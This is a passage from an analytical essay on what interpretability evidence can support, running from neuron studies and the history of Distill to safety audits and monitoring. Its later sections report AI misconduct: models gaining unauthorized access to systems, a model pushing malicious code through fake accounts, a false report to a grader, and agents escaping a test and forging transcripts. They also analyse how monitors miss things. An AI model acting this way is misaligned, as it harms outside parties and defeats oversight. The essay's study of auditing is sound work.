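Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, provide some of the most relevant measurements. They did the work in a fellowship program at Anthropic, whose researchers had developed the theory of superposition. They examined what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the fourth Gospel. The two topics have little in common, but the neuron adds "John" to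 the output in both cases. An automated description of what activates the neuron had not mentioned the name.

In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. If networks routinely stored unrelated features in the same neurons, one would expect a higher figure. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers, scaled up or down, so one that stood for both cats and cars would push toward both whenever it fired. However, the figure depends on the method that translates a neuron's output into concepts. A method that usually reports only the most obvious concept would miss the second.

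A more decisive experiment would decide beforehand how to measure relatedness, then train realistic networks of different sizes on data containing features known to be unrelated. Superposition in neurons predicts that unrelated features will share neurons more often as the networks shrink. If this sharing doesn't increase, even in networks with far too few neurons, the theory is wrong about neurons, whatever happens in the running list.

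### Whether neurons are good units

A neuron could have one clear job and still be a poor unit of analysis if the network needs too many of them at once. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the ablation test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In each family of ordinary (not mixture-of-experts) models, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell as the models grew, for example from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3. But the number rose, because the larger models had so many more neurons:

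| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Tigges and colleagues' model also looks less sparse by this accounting. They kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but left intact another expert that processes every token. Counting that expert, inneratom-ai puts the share at about 18%, or 12% if its neurons go through the same selection as the rest. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which sorted the tokens before they reached the neurons. inneratom-ai has not run this check on Tigges and colleagues' model and warns that it may behave differently.

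These counts help explain how Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right. Cammarata is counting neurons that he can label, while Hilton is estimating how much of a model's workings anyone understands. A label for each of 286,000 neurons would not explain how they produce one word. The counts also support Potts's complaint that the underlying problems are no easier, although starting with labels is surely better than starting without them.

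Neurons have worked moderately well in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without training anything on labeled examples. These neurons usually detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but less well than trained classifiers. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Autoencoders had also struggled against trained probes, so losing to a classifier is not a weakness specific to neurons. Neurons also require no extra training to obtain, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark had already found that autoencoder features were generally no better than neurons.

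Comparing neurons and autoencoder features from the same model, with the same budget for descriptions and the same tasks, would settle the matter. Tigges and colleagues include random directions among their baselines, but autoencoders are the tool that neurons would have to replace. The tasks should include unusual prompts. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the Goodfire work but points out that one original purpose of interpretability was to anticipate harmful behavior that nobody had yet seen. A description that predicts a neuron well on ordinary text may be least reliable when such behavior occurs.

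Nobody outside Goodfire has yet tested the 90% figure itself. inneratom-ai promised a labeling study at the end of November 2026.

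## Which evidence persuaded which audience

By 2020 interpretability researchers knew that people from different fields wanted different kinds of evidence. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues noted that researchers trained in deep learning often asked for a benchmark, while those from human-computer interaction wanted to test explanations on users. Olah and colleagues preferred to study a network as a biologist studies an organism. People seldom record what changed their minds, so the best evidence of what persuaded an audience is usually what its members published, rewarded and rejected.

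### Distill and its readers

*Feature Visualization*, *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors* all appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal. According to the encyclopedia entry *Distill (journal)*, Google, OpenAI, DeepMind and Y Combinator Research founded it in March 2017, and Olah was one of its editors-in-chief. In a launch post also titled *Distill*, Nielsen (2017) wrote that an ideal article would combine explanation, code, data and interactive figures so that readers could work with a model directly.

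Readers of a printed figure see only the cases the author chose, but an interactive figure lets them pick a neuron themselves. An author who includes every neuron therefore has much less room for cherry-picking. Readers who browse generated images may find some ugly ones, but it took an experiment by Borowski and colleagues to show that photographs are a better guide to a neuron's responses.

Few Distill readers went beyond the figures to the code. The journal's editors reported in 2018 that it had reached over a million readers with only 12 papers. Some articles linked to notebooks, web pages where readers can rerun and change the code, and about 3% of those articles' readers opened one. That is more than 6,000 people, probably far more than try to repeat a typical experiment, although opening a notebook takes only a click.

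Distill's editors judged communication alongside scientific integrity, so an author with sound results but poor diagrams could expect a rejection. The journal's instructions warned authors that an outstanding article often took more than 100 hours. The editors also required an article's general description of the work to match its results. They published the reviews of accepted articles, and readers could raise objections after publication.

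Distill's editors suspended the journal in July 2021 and never reopened it. They blamed burnout among the volunteers who ran it (Distill, 2021). They had also stopped believing that a journal would make institutions take unusual articles seriously. In their experience, more liberal institutions accepted good work wherever it appeared, while conservative ones remained unconvinced. If they were right, the format won over few skeptics. Critics had also complained about how many articles the editors wrote themselves, so the editors held back several of their own.

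### Two communities and one subject

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes two groups of researchers who studied language models in parallel. The older group, from natural language processing, began publishing on the inner workings of neural networks around 2016, started the BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and had its own track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) by 2020.

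The newer group came from computer vision and AI safety. Olah had coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which were losing credibility. Studying circuits was a new approach in vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that had spent years arguing about probes, attention and single neurons. Researchers there had often checked their findings about neurons by intervening on the neurons.

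The two groups also published in different places. Language researchers wrote for peer-reviewed conferences, where reviewers expected comparisons with earlier work. Until mid-2023, mechanistic researchers mostly shared their work through blogs, chat servers, invitation-only workshops and forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. Some people in the AI safety community opposed formal publication because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems. Many language researchers didn't know the mechanistic community existed.

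When mechanistic interpretability researchers started submitting to conferences, language researchers complained publicly that the results were old. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper failed to engage with about five years of work, including direct precedents and better baselines. Others called particular findings "not new" or joked that probing was reinvented every year.

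Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the older community, and Wiegreffe took part in the dispute over attention, so they are not neutral, and they chose which complaints to quote. But one of their examples is easy to check. In his popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to the paper on ROME, the method for editing facts, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it in 2020. He also classed patching as mechanistic but ROME as not. He wrote that mechanistic work "feels distinct" in its culture and research taste, which is hard to turn into a standard of evidence.

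Saphra and Wiegreffe credit the newcomers with using interventions more often to check attention patterns, and with making the whole field popular. Charities associated with effective altruism also helped popularize it by giving millions of dollars for mechanistic research, and many language researchers began to call their own work mechanistic. The spread of the word is therefore weak evidence that anyone had found the newer experiments more convincing.

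### Forums, reviewers, companies and the press

In 2023 Stephen Casper, who also led the study of planted trojans, argued in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a series on the Alignment Forum, that interpretability research should produce tools that engineers can use. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites the series when discussing the need for engineering rigor and the problem of cherry-picking, which it defines as showing results only on favorable tasks or hand-picked examples.

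Forum readers encountered the demand for usefulness more than two years before Nanda's team at Google DeepMind adopted it. The team changed course after its own autoencoders did worse than simple probes, so those results probably persuaded it more than Casper's argument did. Forum writers also disagreed on a standard. The post *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* argues that better theory has to come first, because someone who damaged parts of a microprocessor one by one would still not understand how it works.

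Conference reviewers accepted several kinds of evidence. They accepted the paper on the indirect-object circuit and, in 2024, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, which tested six circuits from the literature. Circuits built into a model by hand met that paper's criteria, while those found in trained models met them to varying degrees. Acceptance is a rough guide to what reviewers believed, because it shows only that they thought a paper was worth publishing.

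Other AI researchers were harder to persuade. Chris Potts writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that interpretability researchers are used to responses ranging from skepticism to dismissal, even though their successes are multiplying.

There is less evidence about what persuaded company leaders. They funded much of this research, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay in 2025 on its urgency, but their funding doesn't show which experiments convinced them.

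The closest systematic evidence about the press comes from neuroscience. Gruber (2021), in *Neurons in sparkling space*, collected 108 articles that had an image at the top from ScienceDaily, a website that republishes lightly edited press releases. The sample included 32 brain images made by laboratories. Images with added sparks, lines or bright blobs tended to accompany reports of newly observed activity in neurons. Gruber argues that these effects were part of the scientists' case, because a plain picture of a cell doesn't show it doing anything. If so, journalists aren't solely to blame for attractive pictures.

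### Whether pictures persuade by themselves

One simple explanation for the early success of generated images is that people believe whatever comes with a striking picture. McCabe and Castel (2008), in *Seeing is believing*, tested this idea with brain images. They gave 156 students three short articles about invented studies, each containing a mistake in reasoning. One concluded that watching television improves mathematical ability because television and mathematics both activate the temporal lobe. Every student saw one article with a brain image, one with a bar graph and one with neither, and rated on a four-point scale whether the reasoning made sense. Ratings were highest with the brain image. The bar graph showed the same data but made no difference to the ratings.

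A second experiment, with 128 students, compared brain images with colorful maps of brain activity that looked less like brains. The brain images did slightly better, but the difference was significant at the usual 5% level only in a one-sided test. In the third experiment, 108 students read a real BBC article about detecting criminals with brain scans. Those who saw a brain image agreed more with the claim that scans can serve as lie detectors. The effects in the three experiments were 0.26, 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations, which McCabe and Castel described as small to medium.

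Other writers were less careful. Scientific American's *The seductive allure of neuroscience and the science of persuasion* describes how the study helped spread the idea that brain scans had undue influence over scientists, funding agencies and the public. But Michael, Newman and colleagues had trouble reproducing the finding when they tried to build on it, as they report in *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image* (2013). They then repeated the original study's third experiment, which had produced the largest effect, ten times with a total of 1,971 people. The difference favored the brain image in six of the repetitions and went the other way in four.

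When the original data were included, the brain image raised agreement by 0.07 points on the four-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with 0.26 in the original data alone. An effect of 0.07 is equivalent to seven readers in 100 moving up one point and the rest not moving. Munoz, writing for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, reports that Cayce Hook and Martha Farah also found no special effect of brain images.

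Michael and colleagues considered whether people had become more skeptical about neuroscience. They ran five replications of a different study, in which irrelevant wording about the brain had made explanations more satisfying. The wording still had an effect, of 0.40 points on a seven-point scale. Irrelevant neuroscience could therefore still sway people, but brain images added little.

These experiments remove most of the support for the general claim that pictures persuade, but they don't show that generated images had no influence on interpretability researchers. The brain images repeated what the text already said and were shown mostly to students and members of the public, whereas the generated images in interpretability papers were often the main evidence for a claim and were read by specialists. A closer test would compare how reviewers judge the same interpretability paper with and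 without its images.

### Rival explanations for the shift

If Daston and Galison's account applies here, researchers should have preferred whatever evidence guarded against the error they feared most. There are three simpler explanations. Language models offered no pictures to show, cheaper computing made interventions easy, and machine learning already rewarded benchmarks. All of them could be partly right, so it helps to compare them episode by episode:

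| Episode | Ideals of objectivity | No pictures to show | Cheaper computing | Existing benchmark habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated images, 2013–2017 | Partly | No | No | No |
| Probes of language models, from about 2015 | No | Yes | No | Partly |
| Controls for saliency maps, from 2018 | Partly | No | No | No |
| Interventions, from about 2020 | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Inspection of autoencoder features, 2023–2024 | Yes | No | Partly | No |
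| Shared benchmarks, 2023–2025 | No | No | Partly | Partly |

The lack of pictures in language research explains the spread of probes there well. A program can make a pixel slightly brighter, but it can't make the word "cat" slightly more like "dog" and still have a word, so generating readable text that excites a neuron is much harder than generating an image that does. Saphra and Wiegreffe confirm that saliency maps dominated vision research while language researchers mainly used probes, attention maps and similar methods. Some researchers then grew dissatisfied with probes and turned to interventions. But Adebayo and colleagues ran their control experiments on image classifiers, where pictures were plentiful. Language researchers also had attention weights to look at, and they soon argued about those as well.

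Cheaper computing is a weak explanation for the first interventions. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert used 2,560 optimization steps to make one image, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network. Removing a neuron and measuring the effect on 1,000 photographs takes about 1,000 forward passes, so the intervention need not have required more computation than the image. Computing power mattered more for scale. Without enough of it, researchers could not have searched 32,000 connections for a circuit, trained autoencoders with millions of features, or planted behaviors in 56 copies of a large model. Computing power still limited Mueller and colleagues' benchmark in 2025.

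The habit of using benchmarks is too old to explain the timing by itself. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces it to the late 1980s, when a graduate student, David Aha, helped make several datasets widely available through the UCI repository. Researchers could then rank learning algorithms by their performance on unseen test data. This habit may have made a probe's accuracy score seem like familiar evidence. But the best-known image classification contest ran from 2010 to 2017, and during those years researchers accepted pictures as explanations of the networks that competed in it.

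According to *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), Bernard Koch and David Peterson argue in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024) that scientists who can earn prestigious publications only by setting accuracy records will improve proven methods and avoid inventing new ones. Koch and Peterson partly blame this for the rapid decline of several rival approaches to AI after about 2014.

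Benchmarks may have become more important in interpretability because mechanistic researchers began to want conference papers. These researchers mostly stayed away from conferences until mid-2023, and benchmarks for their methods became prominent between 2023 and 2025. However, a benchmark also needs known correct answers, and Tracr, which made it easy to build networks with known workings, appeared only in 2023. Either change could explain the timing.

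The ideals of objectivity explain more about how researchers argued than about when they changed methods. They fit the return to visual inspection in 2023 and 2024, which a growing preference for benchmarks would not predict. Olah and Jermyn defended that return on grounds close to the ideal of trained judgment. Their essay on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread cites the discovery of superconductivity, where the question was whether the electrical resistance was zero and nobody needed a summary statistic. The ideals also help explain Cammarata's decision to sort photographs without knowing how strongly the neuron had responded, although blinding is common in many sciences and researchers may just have copied it.

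The account explains motives less well. It fits the way saliency maps failed, but the researchers who introduced controls were mostly reacting to the failure itself, and Redwood Research mainly wanted tests that would scale. John Pickstone's emphasis on what works in practice explains these two episodes better, and it requires no claim about what scientists feared.

### Making standards binding

Most of these standards are voluntary, so they are little help to a hospital or regulator deciding whether to trust a particular paper. Lan and colleagues open with a case that peer review did not settle. Two papers, from 2023 and 2024, both passed peer review but gave conflicting explanations of how small trained networks perform group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining things, such as carrying out one rearrangement of some objects after another. In 2025 a third paper brought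 the two accounts into one framework and showed that each was partly right, and that differences in experimental method had made them impossible to compare directly.

Lan and colleagues conclude that the field needs a system for checking claims after publication. They propose a public platform where researchers would post replications, failed experiments, criticisms and partial results, most of which now get lost in chat servers and social media threads. Users would draw up guidelines and revise them as evidence came in. The first guidelines would target familiar mistakes. For example, researchers using activation patching would have to try several sets of prompts and report how much the results varied, and those proposing a new method would have to run it on a random network or scrambled labels.

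Lan and colleagues also want software to track what each claim depends on. If a circuit claim relied on an assumption that later proved false, the software would lower the claim's score and alert anyone following it. For example, if a claim needs four independent assumptions, each 90% likely to be true, the chance that all four hold is only about 66%. Readers who consider the assumptions one at a time could easily miss this. In practice, the assumptions are rarely independent and nobody knows their probabilities, so a precise score could be misleading. Lan and colleagues say that people would have to verify the scores.

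The conflicting papers are good evidence that peer review can miss a disagreement. They are weaker evidence that guidelines would have resolved it, because both papers might have passed a checklist, and the third group needed a better theory to reconcile them. Common methods could still have helped by making the conflict easier to see.

Lan and colleagues also believe that industries such as medicine underuse interpretability because outsiders can't certify its findings. That may be part of the reason, but outsiders may also have found that simpler methods work just as well. Their appeal to outsiders resembles Theodore Porter's account of experts who adopt strict rules to gain trust. But the pressure from outsiders came late, after researchers had been imposing controls on one another for eight years.

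Lan and colleagues want the proposed guidelines to be minimal and open to revision, and warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigor. They point to biology, where an agreed standard specifies what researchers must report about experiments that measure the activity of many genes at once. The guidelines would become binding if journals, funders or regulators refused work that ignored them, but Lan and colleagues leave open who would do this for interpretability. They presented the paper in July 2026 at the main ACL conference, the usual venue for the language researchers who had complained about being ignored, so a standard might at least reach both communities.

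Finding people to do the work is harder. *Distill* already had public reviews and let readers object after publication, but its volunteers burned out on a small number of articles. Lan and colleagues have not yet recruited users for their platform, but hope to attract them with public credit for reviews and replications, which currently do little for a researcher's career. *Distill*'s editors found that reviewers would put in orders of magnitude more effort when they thought a paper mattered to the field. A platform might therefore do better to start with a few disputed results that many others rely on, such as the indirect-object circuit, than to try to cover everything.

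## What the evidence can support in a safety claim

Companies have to decide whether a model is safe enough to release before interpretability researchers agree on a standard of evidence. Developers now use evidence from inside their models to make these decisions. How much that evidence helps depends largely on whether the claim is that a model has a flaw or that it doesn't.

### Finding a flaw and ruling one out

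One well-tested case can establish that a flaw exists. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent recognition of tests, the model misbehaved, which was good evidence that its perfect score had been misleading. That evidence would be just as strong if the method missed most other problems. Showing that a model has no hidden flaw of some kind is harder, because the strength of the evidence from a search that finds nothing depends on its miss rate, the share of real flaws it would fail to find.

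Suppose that researchers plant a flaw in each of 30 models and a tool finds all 30. If the tool's true miss rate is p, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

If a method finds all 30 planted flaws, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still almost 10%. A single miss would raise that limit to about 15%. With n planted flaws and no misses, the limit is roughly 3/n, so it takes about 300 flaws to reach 1% and about 3,000 to reach 0.1%.

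Current benchmarks are much smaller than that. A perfect score on the 56 models of AuditBench would put the limit at about 5%. But there are only 14 different behaviors across those models, and a tool that finds a behavior in one model may well find it in the others that have it. If each behavior counts as one test, the limit is about 19%.

The calculation also assumes that real flaws resemble planted ones, and planting more flaws in the same way can't test that assumption. On AuditBench, the tool that worked best on models trained with documents helped little on the hardest models. A developer who had tested only on models trained with documents would have badly underestimated the miss rate for the rest.

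How much assurance a clean result gives also depends on how likely the flaw was before the test. If one model in five has the flaw, and a tool misses 10% of flaws and never raises a false alarm, a model that passes still has a 2.4% chance of having it. If the tool misses half, the chance is 11%. For something like a hidden objective in a commercial model, nobody knows how common the flaw is or how often the tool would miss it.

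Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a real search that missed an incident, although it searched transcripts rather than activations. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. It had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic noticed this set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while preparing material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

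Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and the search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is much better evidence than the July scan. But it tests the method on only four incidents, all of which Anthropic already knew about, and finding all four is compatible with a miss rate as high as 53%. The July scan missed the fourth incident because nobody had looked at the right transcripts. A test on planted cases would reveal that kind of miss only if someone hid the cases in the raw logs before anyone decided what to scan, so a measured miss rate can leave such misses out.

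### Monitors that read activations

Developers also use internal evidence while their models are running. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system for its internal traffic that begins with activation probes, which need so little compute that they can run on every token a model produces. The system then uses a model to review the traffic, an agent to investigate, a further automated investigation and finally people.

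A probe supports only a claim of readability, the second of the five levels, but that is enough for an alarm. If a pattern of activations reliably accompanies attempts to get around a restriction, it can trigger a review whether or not it causes the attempts. The probe's weakness, which Hewitt and Liang's control tasks exposed, is that it may have learned something else that happened to accompany misbehavior in its training examples.

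The arrangement of monitoring layers matters as much as their quality. Suppose a probe misses 10% of bad actions, and a reviewer checks only the actions the probe flags and misses 10% of the bad ones among them. Together they catch 81% of bad actions and miss 19%, so adding the reviewer reduces false alarms but increases misses. If both checked every action and either could raise an alarm, they would miss only 1%, provided their mistakes were unrelated.

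OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits its current traffic, and has people try to defeat the system. These tests have complementary weaknesses. Recorded incidents are real, but they include only what somebody has already caught. Testers can simulate as many attacks as they like, but real ones may look different. An audit can find real misses if it samples traffic that no monitor flagged, but serious misbehavior is probably so rare that the sample would have to be huge. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one unflagged transcript in 100,000 contains serious misbehavior, auditors would need to check about 300,000 transcripts and find none.

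### Natural language autoencoders

Probes can find only what someone has trained them to find. Sparse autoencoders avoid this limit, but someone has to work out what their features mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, May 2026) introduced a method that turns an activation directly into a paragraph of English.

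The method uses two copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* receives a single activation h and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The *reconstructor* sees only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training reduces the average value of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. As in a sparse autoencoder, the information has to pass through a narrow channel, but here the channel is a piece of text.

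Copies of the model can't do this at first, and the verbalizer writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and describe what a language model would be representing at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these descriptions, after which the text preserved about 30–40% of the variation in activations. They then used reinforcement learning to make the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that the reconstructor could use, while training the reconstructor on the same descriptions. This raised the figure to 60–80%.

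This objective does not reward a description for being true. Anthropic explains in a public summary that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so reconstruction accuracy has to serve as a proxy for the description's accuracy. The objective also does not require the text to be readable. In some early runs without the practice stage, the text degenerated into gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

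The two copies might therefore have developed a private code inside ordinary-looking sentences. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the plain meaning of the text.

The verbalizer's descriptions are often wrong in their details. Given a text about Korean historical records, it named a particular chronicle that the text did not mention. Further training did not make false claims about the text less common. Claims about general themes were more reliable, as were claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighboring tokens. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

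Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested natural language autoencoders on the auditing game in which a model secretly exploits an automatic grader's mistakes, because the correct answer was known. Earlier agents had succeeded only with access to the training data, which included documents describing those mistakes. Agents with a natural language autoencoder identified the objective without that data. In a typical success, the agent asked for a recipe, the model added chocolate because graders supposedly liked it, and the autoencoder's descriptions included a reference to this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. When agents could search the training documents, they did well with search alone, and adding the natural language autoencoder did not improve their results.

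The agents' success without the training data addresses the main objection to the earlier audits, but it is weaker evidence of how often the method would miss a flaw. Every audit was of the same model, so the success rate measures how reliably an agent finds one objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained the autoencoder at a layer where earlier work had already found a feature for grader bias. When they used a later layer, the descriptions included some of the model's odd habits but never the reward model. An investigator who doesn't know what the flaw is would have no earlier finding to guide the choice of layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the scoring rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, because the old rules had undervalued it. They checked the new rules against 22 reports they had graded by hand, but the change favored the tool they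 were testing.

### Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method on the model, in which nobody had planted anything. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. The method's descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne.

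The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They looked for such examples and found them. This is the most convincing case in the paper, because the descriptions led to a prediction about something outside the model that could easily have been wrong. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would test more directly whether they caused the behavior.

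Another case concerned honesty. The model calculated 491 as the answer to an arithmetic problem, then ran a tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had relied on its earlier answer. This interpretation was supported by an *attribution graph*, which uses gradients to estimate how features affect an output. The descriptions referred to deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

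The attribution graph is good evidence for the account of where the answer came from. The conclusion about planning is weaker because it depends on not finding a plan to deceive, and it is not known how often the method misses such plans.

The most systematic work was on whether the model recognizes that it is being tested. One test checks whether the model will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer intends to replace it and is having an affair. In one run it declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". To measure this more generally, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if any description referred to a test.

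The measure flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of these the model never mentioned a test in its own text. The comparison is rough because 2 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%. Small errors also add up when the measure checks 50 tokens per transcript. If each description had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of mentioning a test by mistake, the measure would flag about 5% of transcripts.

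Two experiments checked whether the measure changed when it should. In the first, the researchers computed a direction from prompts in which the model was told it was being tested, then added it to the activations or subtracted it. The share of flagged transcripts rose and fell as expected, which mainly shows that the verbalizer can report what someone has put into an activation. In the second, they rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, for example by turning a chemistry problem into a message from someone in a laboratory. The flagged share fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, although several of the differences were within the noise. This is better evidence because the researchers changed only the prompt. However, the measure also counted descriptions that only named a benchmark, and a model could recognize the style of an exam question without registering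 that it is being tested.

On the blackmail test, the measure flagged fewer transcripts than the number in which the model openly mentioned being tested, partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response. But even the tokens next to such a mention produced descriptions that left it out. This is one of the few naturally occurring cases where the researchers had something close to the right answer to check the tool against.

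### The persuasive picture in words

A generated image of fur and eyes looks odd enough to make a reader cautious. A verbalizer started as a language model, so it would write fluently even when its description of an activation was wrong. Generated images that relied on a second network for their realism had the same weakness.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues write that their practice stage deliberately "leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, since it teaches the verbalizer to imitate another model's speculative descriptions of a language model's processing. The verbalizer might also infer things that the activation doesn't contain. The researchers measured errors only in claims about the input text, which anyone can check against the text. The claims that matter most for safety are about what the model has recognized or intends, and there is nothing to check those against. Anthropic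 nevertheless advertises the method as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text", which is a stronger claim than any in the paper.

Words may need more caution than pictures did, since irrelevant wording about the brain swayed Michael and colleagues' readers more than brain images did. A suitable negative control would give auditors descriptions of activations from a *different* transcript on a similar subject. If they still reached the same conclusions, those conclusions would be coming from the transcript they were auditing and their own expectations.

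The safest use of the text is as a source of hypotheses, which is how Anthropic's researchers mostly used it. They also tested descriptions by editing them. When the model had begun a couplet about a carrot, the descriptions suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This changed the rhyme as intended roughly half the time. Replacing the activation outright did not change the rhyme, so the description had captured at best part of the plan.

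We can use the levels of claim from neuron 3b:379 to judge what the findings from Anthropic's audits support. In the case from Claude Mythos Preview, the model used a macro against instructions and then set a variable declaring that it had used none. The descriptions referred to misleading a grader, but the model's own text didn't.

| Model and finding | Main check | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
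| Sonnet 4.5: direction for recognizing tests | Subtracting it increased misbehavior | The model uses it, though the direction may contain something else |
| Opus 4.6: replies in the wrong language | Faulty training data matched the prediction | The language is readable early, and the data is a likely cause |
| Opus 4.6: ignored tool result | Attribution graph | Part of a role, in one transcript |
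| Opus 4.6: unspoken recognition of tests | More realistic prompts | Readable information about tests |
| Mythos Preview: false statement about macros | A related experiment on Opus 4.6 | Readable information about a grader, in one transcript |

None of these findings comes near completeness, which is the level a developer would need in order to say that nothing else is wrong.

### Investigating incidents

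After an incident, investigators know that something went wrong and want to know why. A model that deliberately sabotages a program may write the same code as one that misunderstands its instructions, but the two cases call for different responses. Internal evidence seems well suited to telling them apart, because investigators can concentrate on a few known transcripts.

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that models had acted against real people during its cybersecurity tests. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs.

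XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organizations investigated but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Training may have improved, or the newer models may be recognizing the test. Behavior in the test can't settle this, because both explanations predict good behavior there. Subtracting a direction for recognizing tests, as was done with Sonnet 4.5, would give more useful evidence. If misbehavior returned, recognition would be the likelier explanation. If it didn't, better training would become more plausible, though the direction might have captured only part of the recognition.

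Anthropic's September assessment of the other four incidents also used internal evidence. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that the assessment combined an analysis of activations with resampling. In resampling, investigators rerun a model from the same point to see how often it acts the same way, which shows whether an action was a fluke. Changing the context before each run can also show what prompted the action. Neither method requires access to activations, so both are good independent checks on what the activations seem to show.

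The largest incident of the year produced no evidence from the models' internals. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, points out that METR and Redwood Research had to work mainly from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. METR found that agents had successfully altered parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it could not rule out better forgeries. The investigators could not query the main model. By Henry's count, METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation", "interpretability" or "mechanistic".

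Henry concludes that the model could have been read but was not. He is right that nobody had the chance to look, but looking might not have helped much. He cites *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which admits that most techniques struggle with large models acting over long periods. Natural language autoencoders also struggle, because describing every token becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens. Investigators would have had to choose which passages to read, probably from the transcripts that the agents had been editing.

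### What developers expect from interpretability

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, holds the most optimistic well-known position. *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) compares the long-term aim to a brain scan with a high probability of finding a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Amodei argues that behavior is poor evidence about deception because a deceptive model would hide its deception. He set Anthropic the goal of making interpretability able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He predicted slower progress, betting strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced AI within five to ten years.

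The comparison with medicine omits that doctors can learn how often scans miss tumors, because surgery, biopsies and later illness reveal the missed ones. Researchers have no equivalent check for hidden objectives, except in models where they planted them. Also, because the goal is worded as finding "most" problems, a tool that found 60% of them would meet it, but developers could not treat a clean scan as proof of safety.

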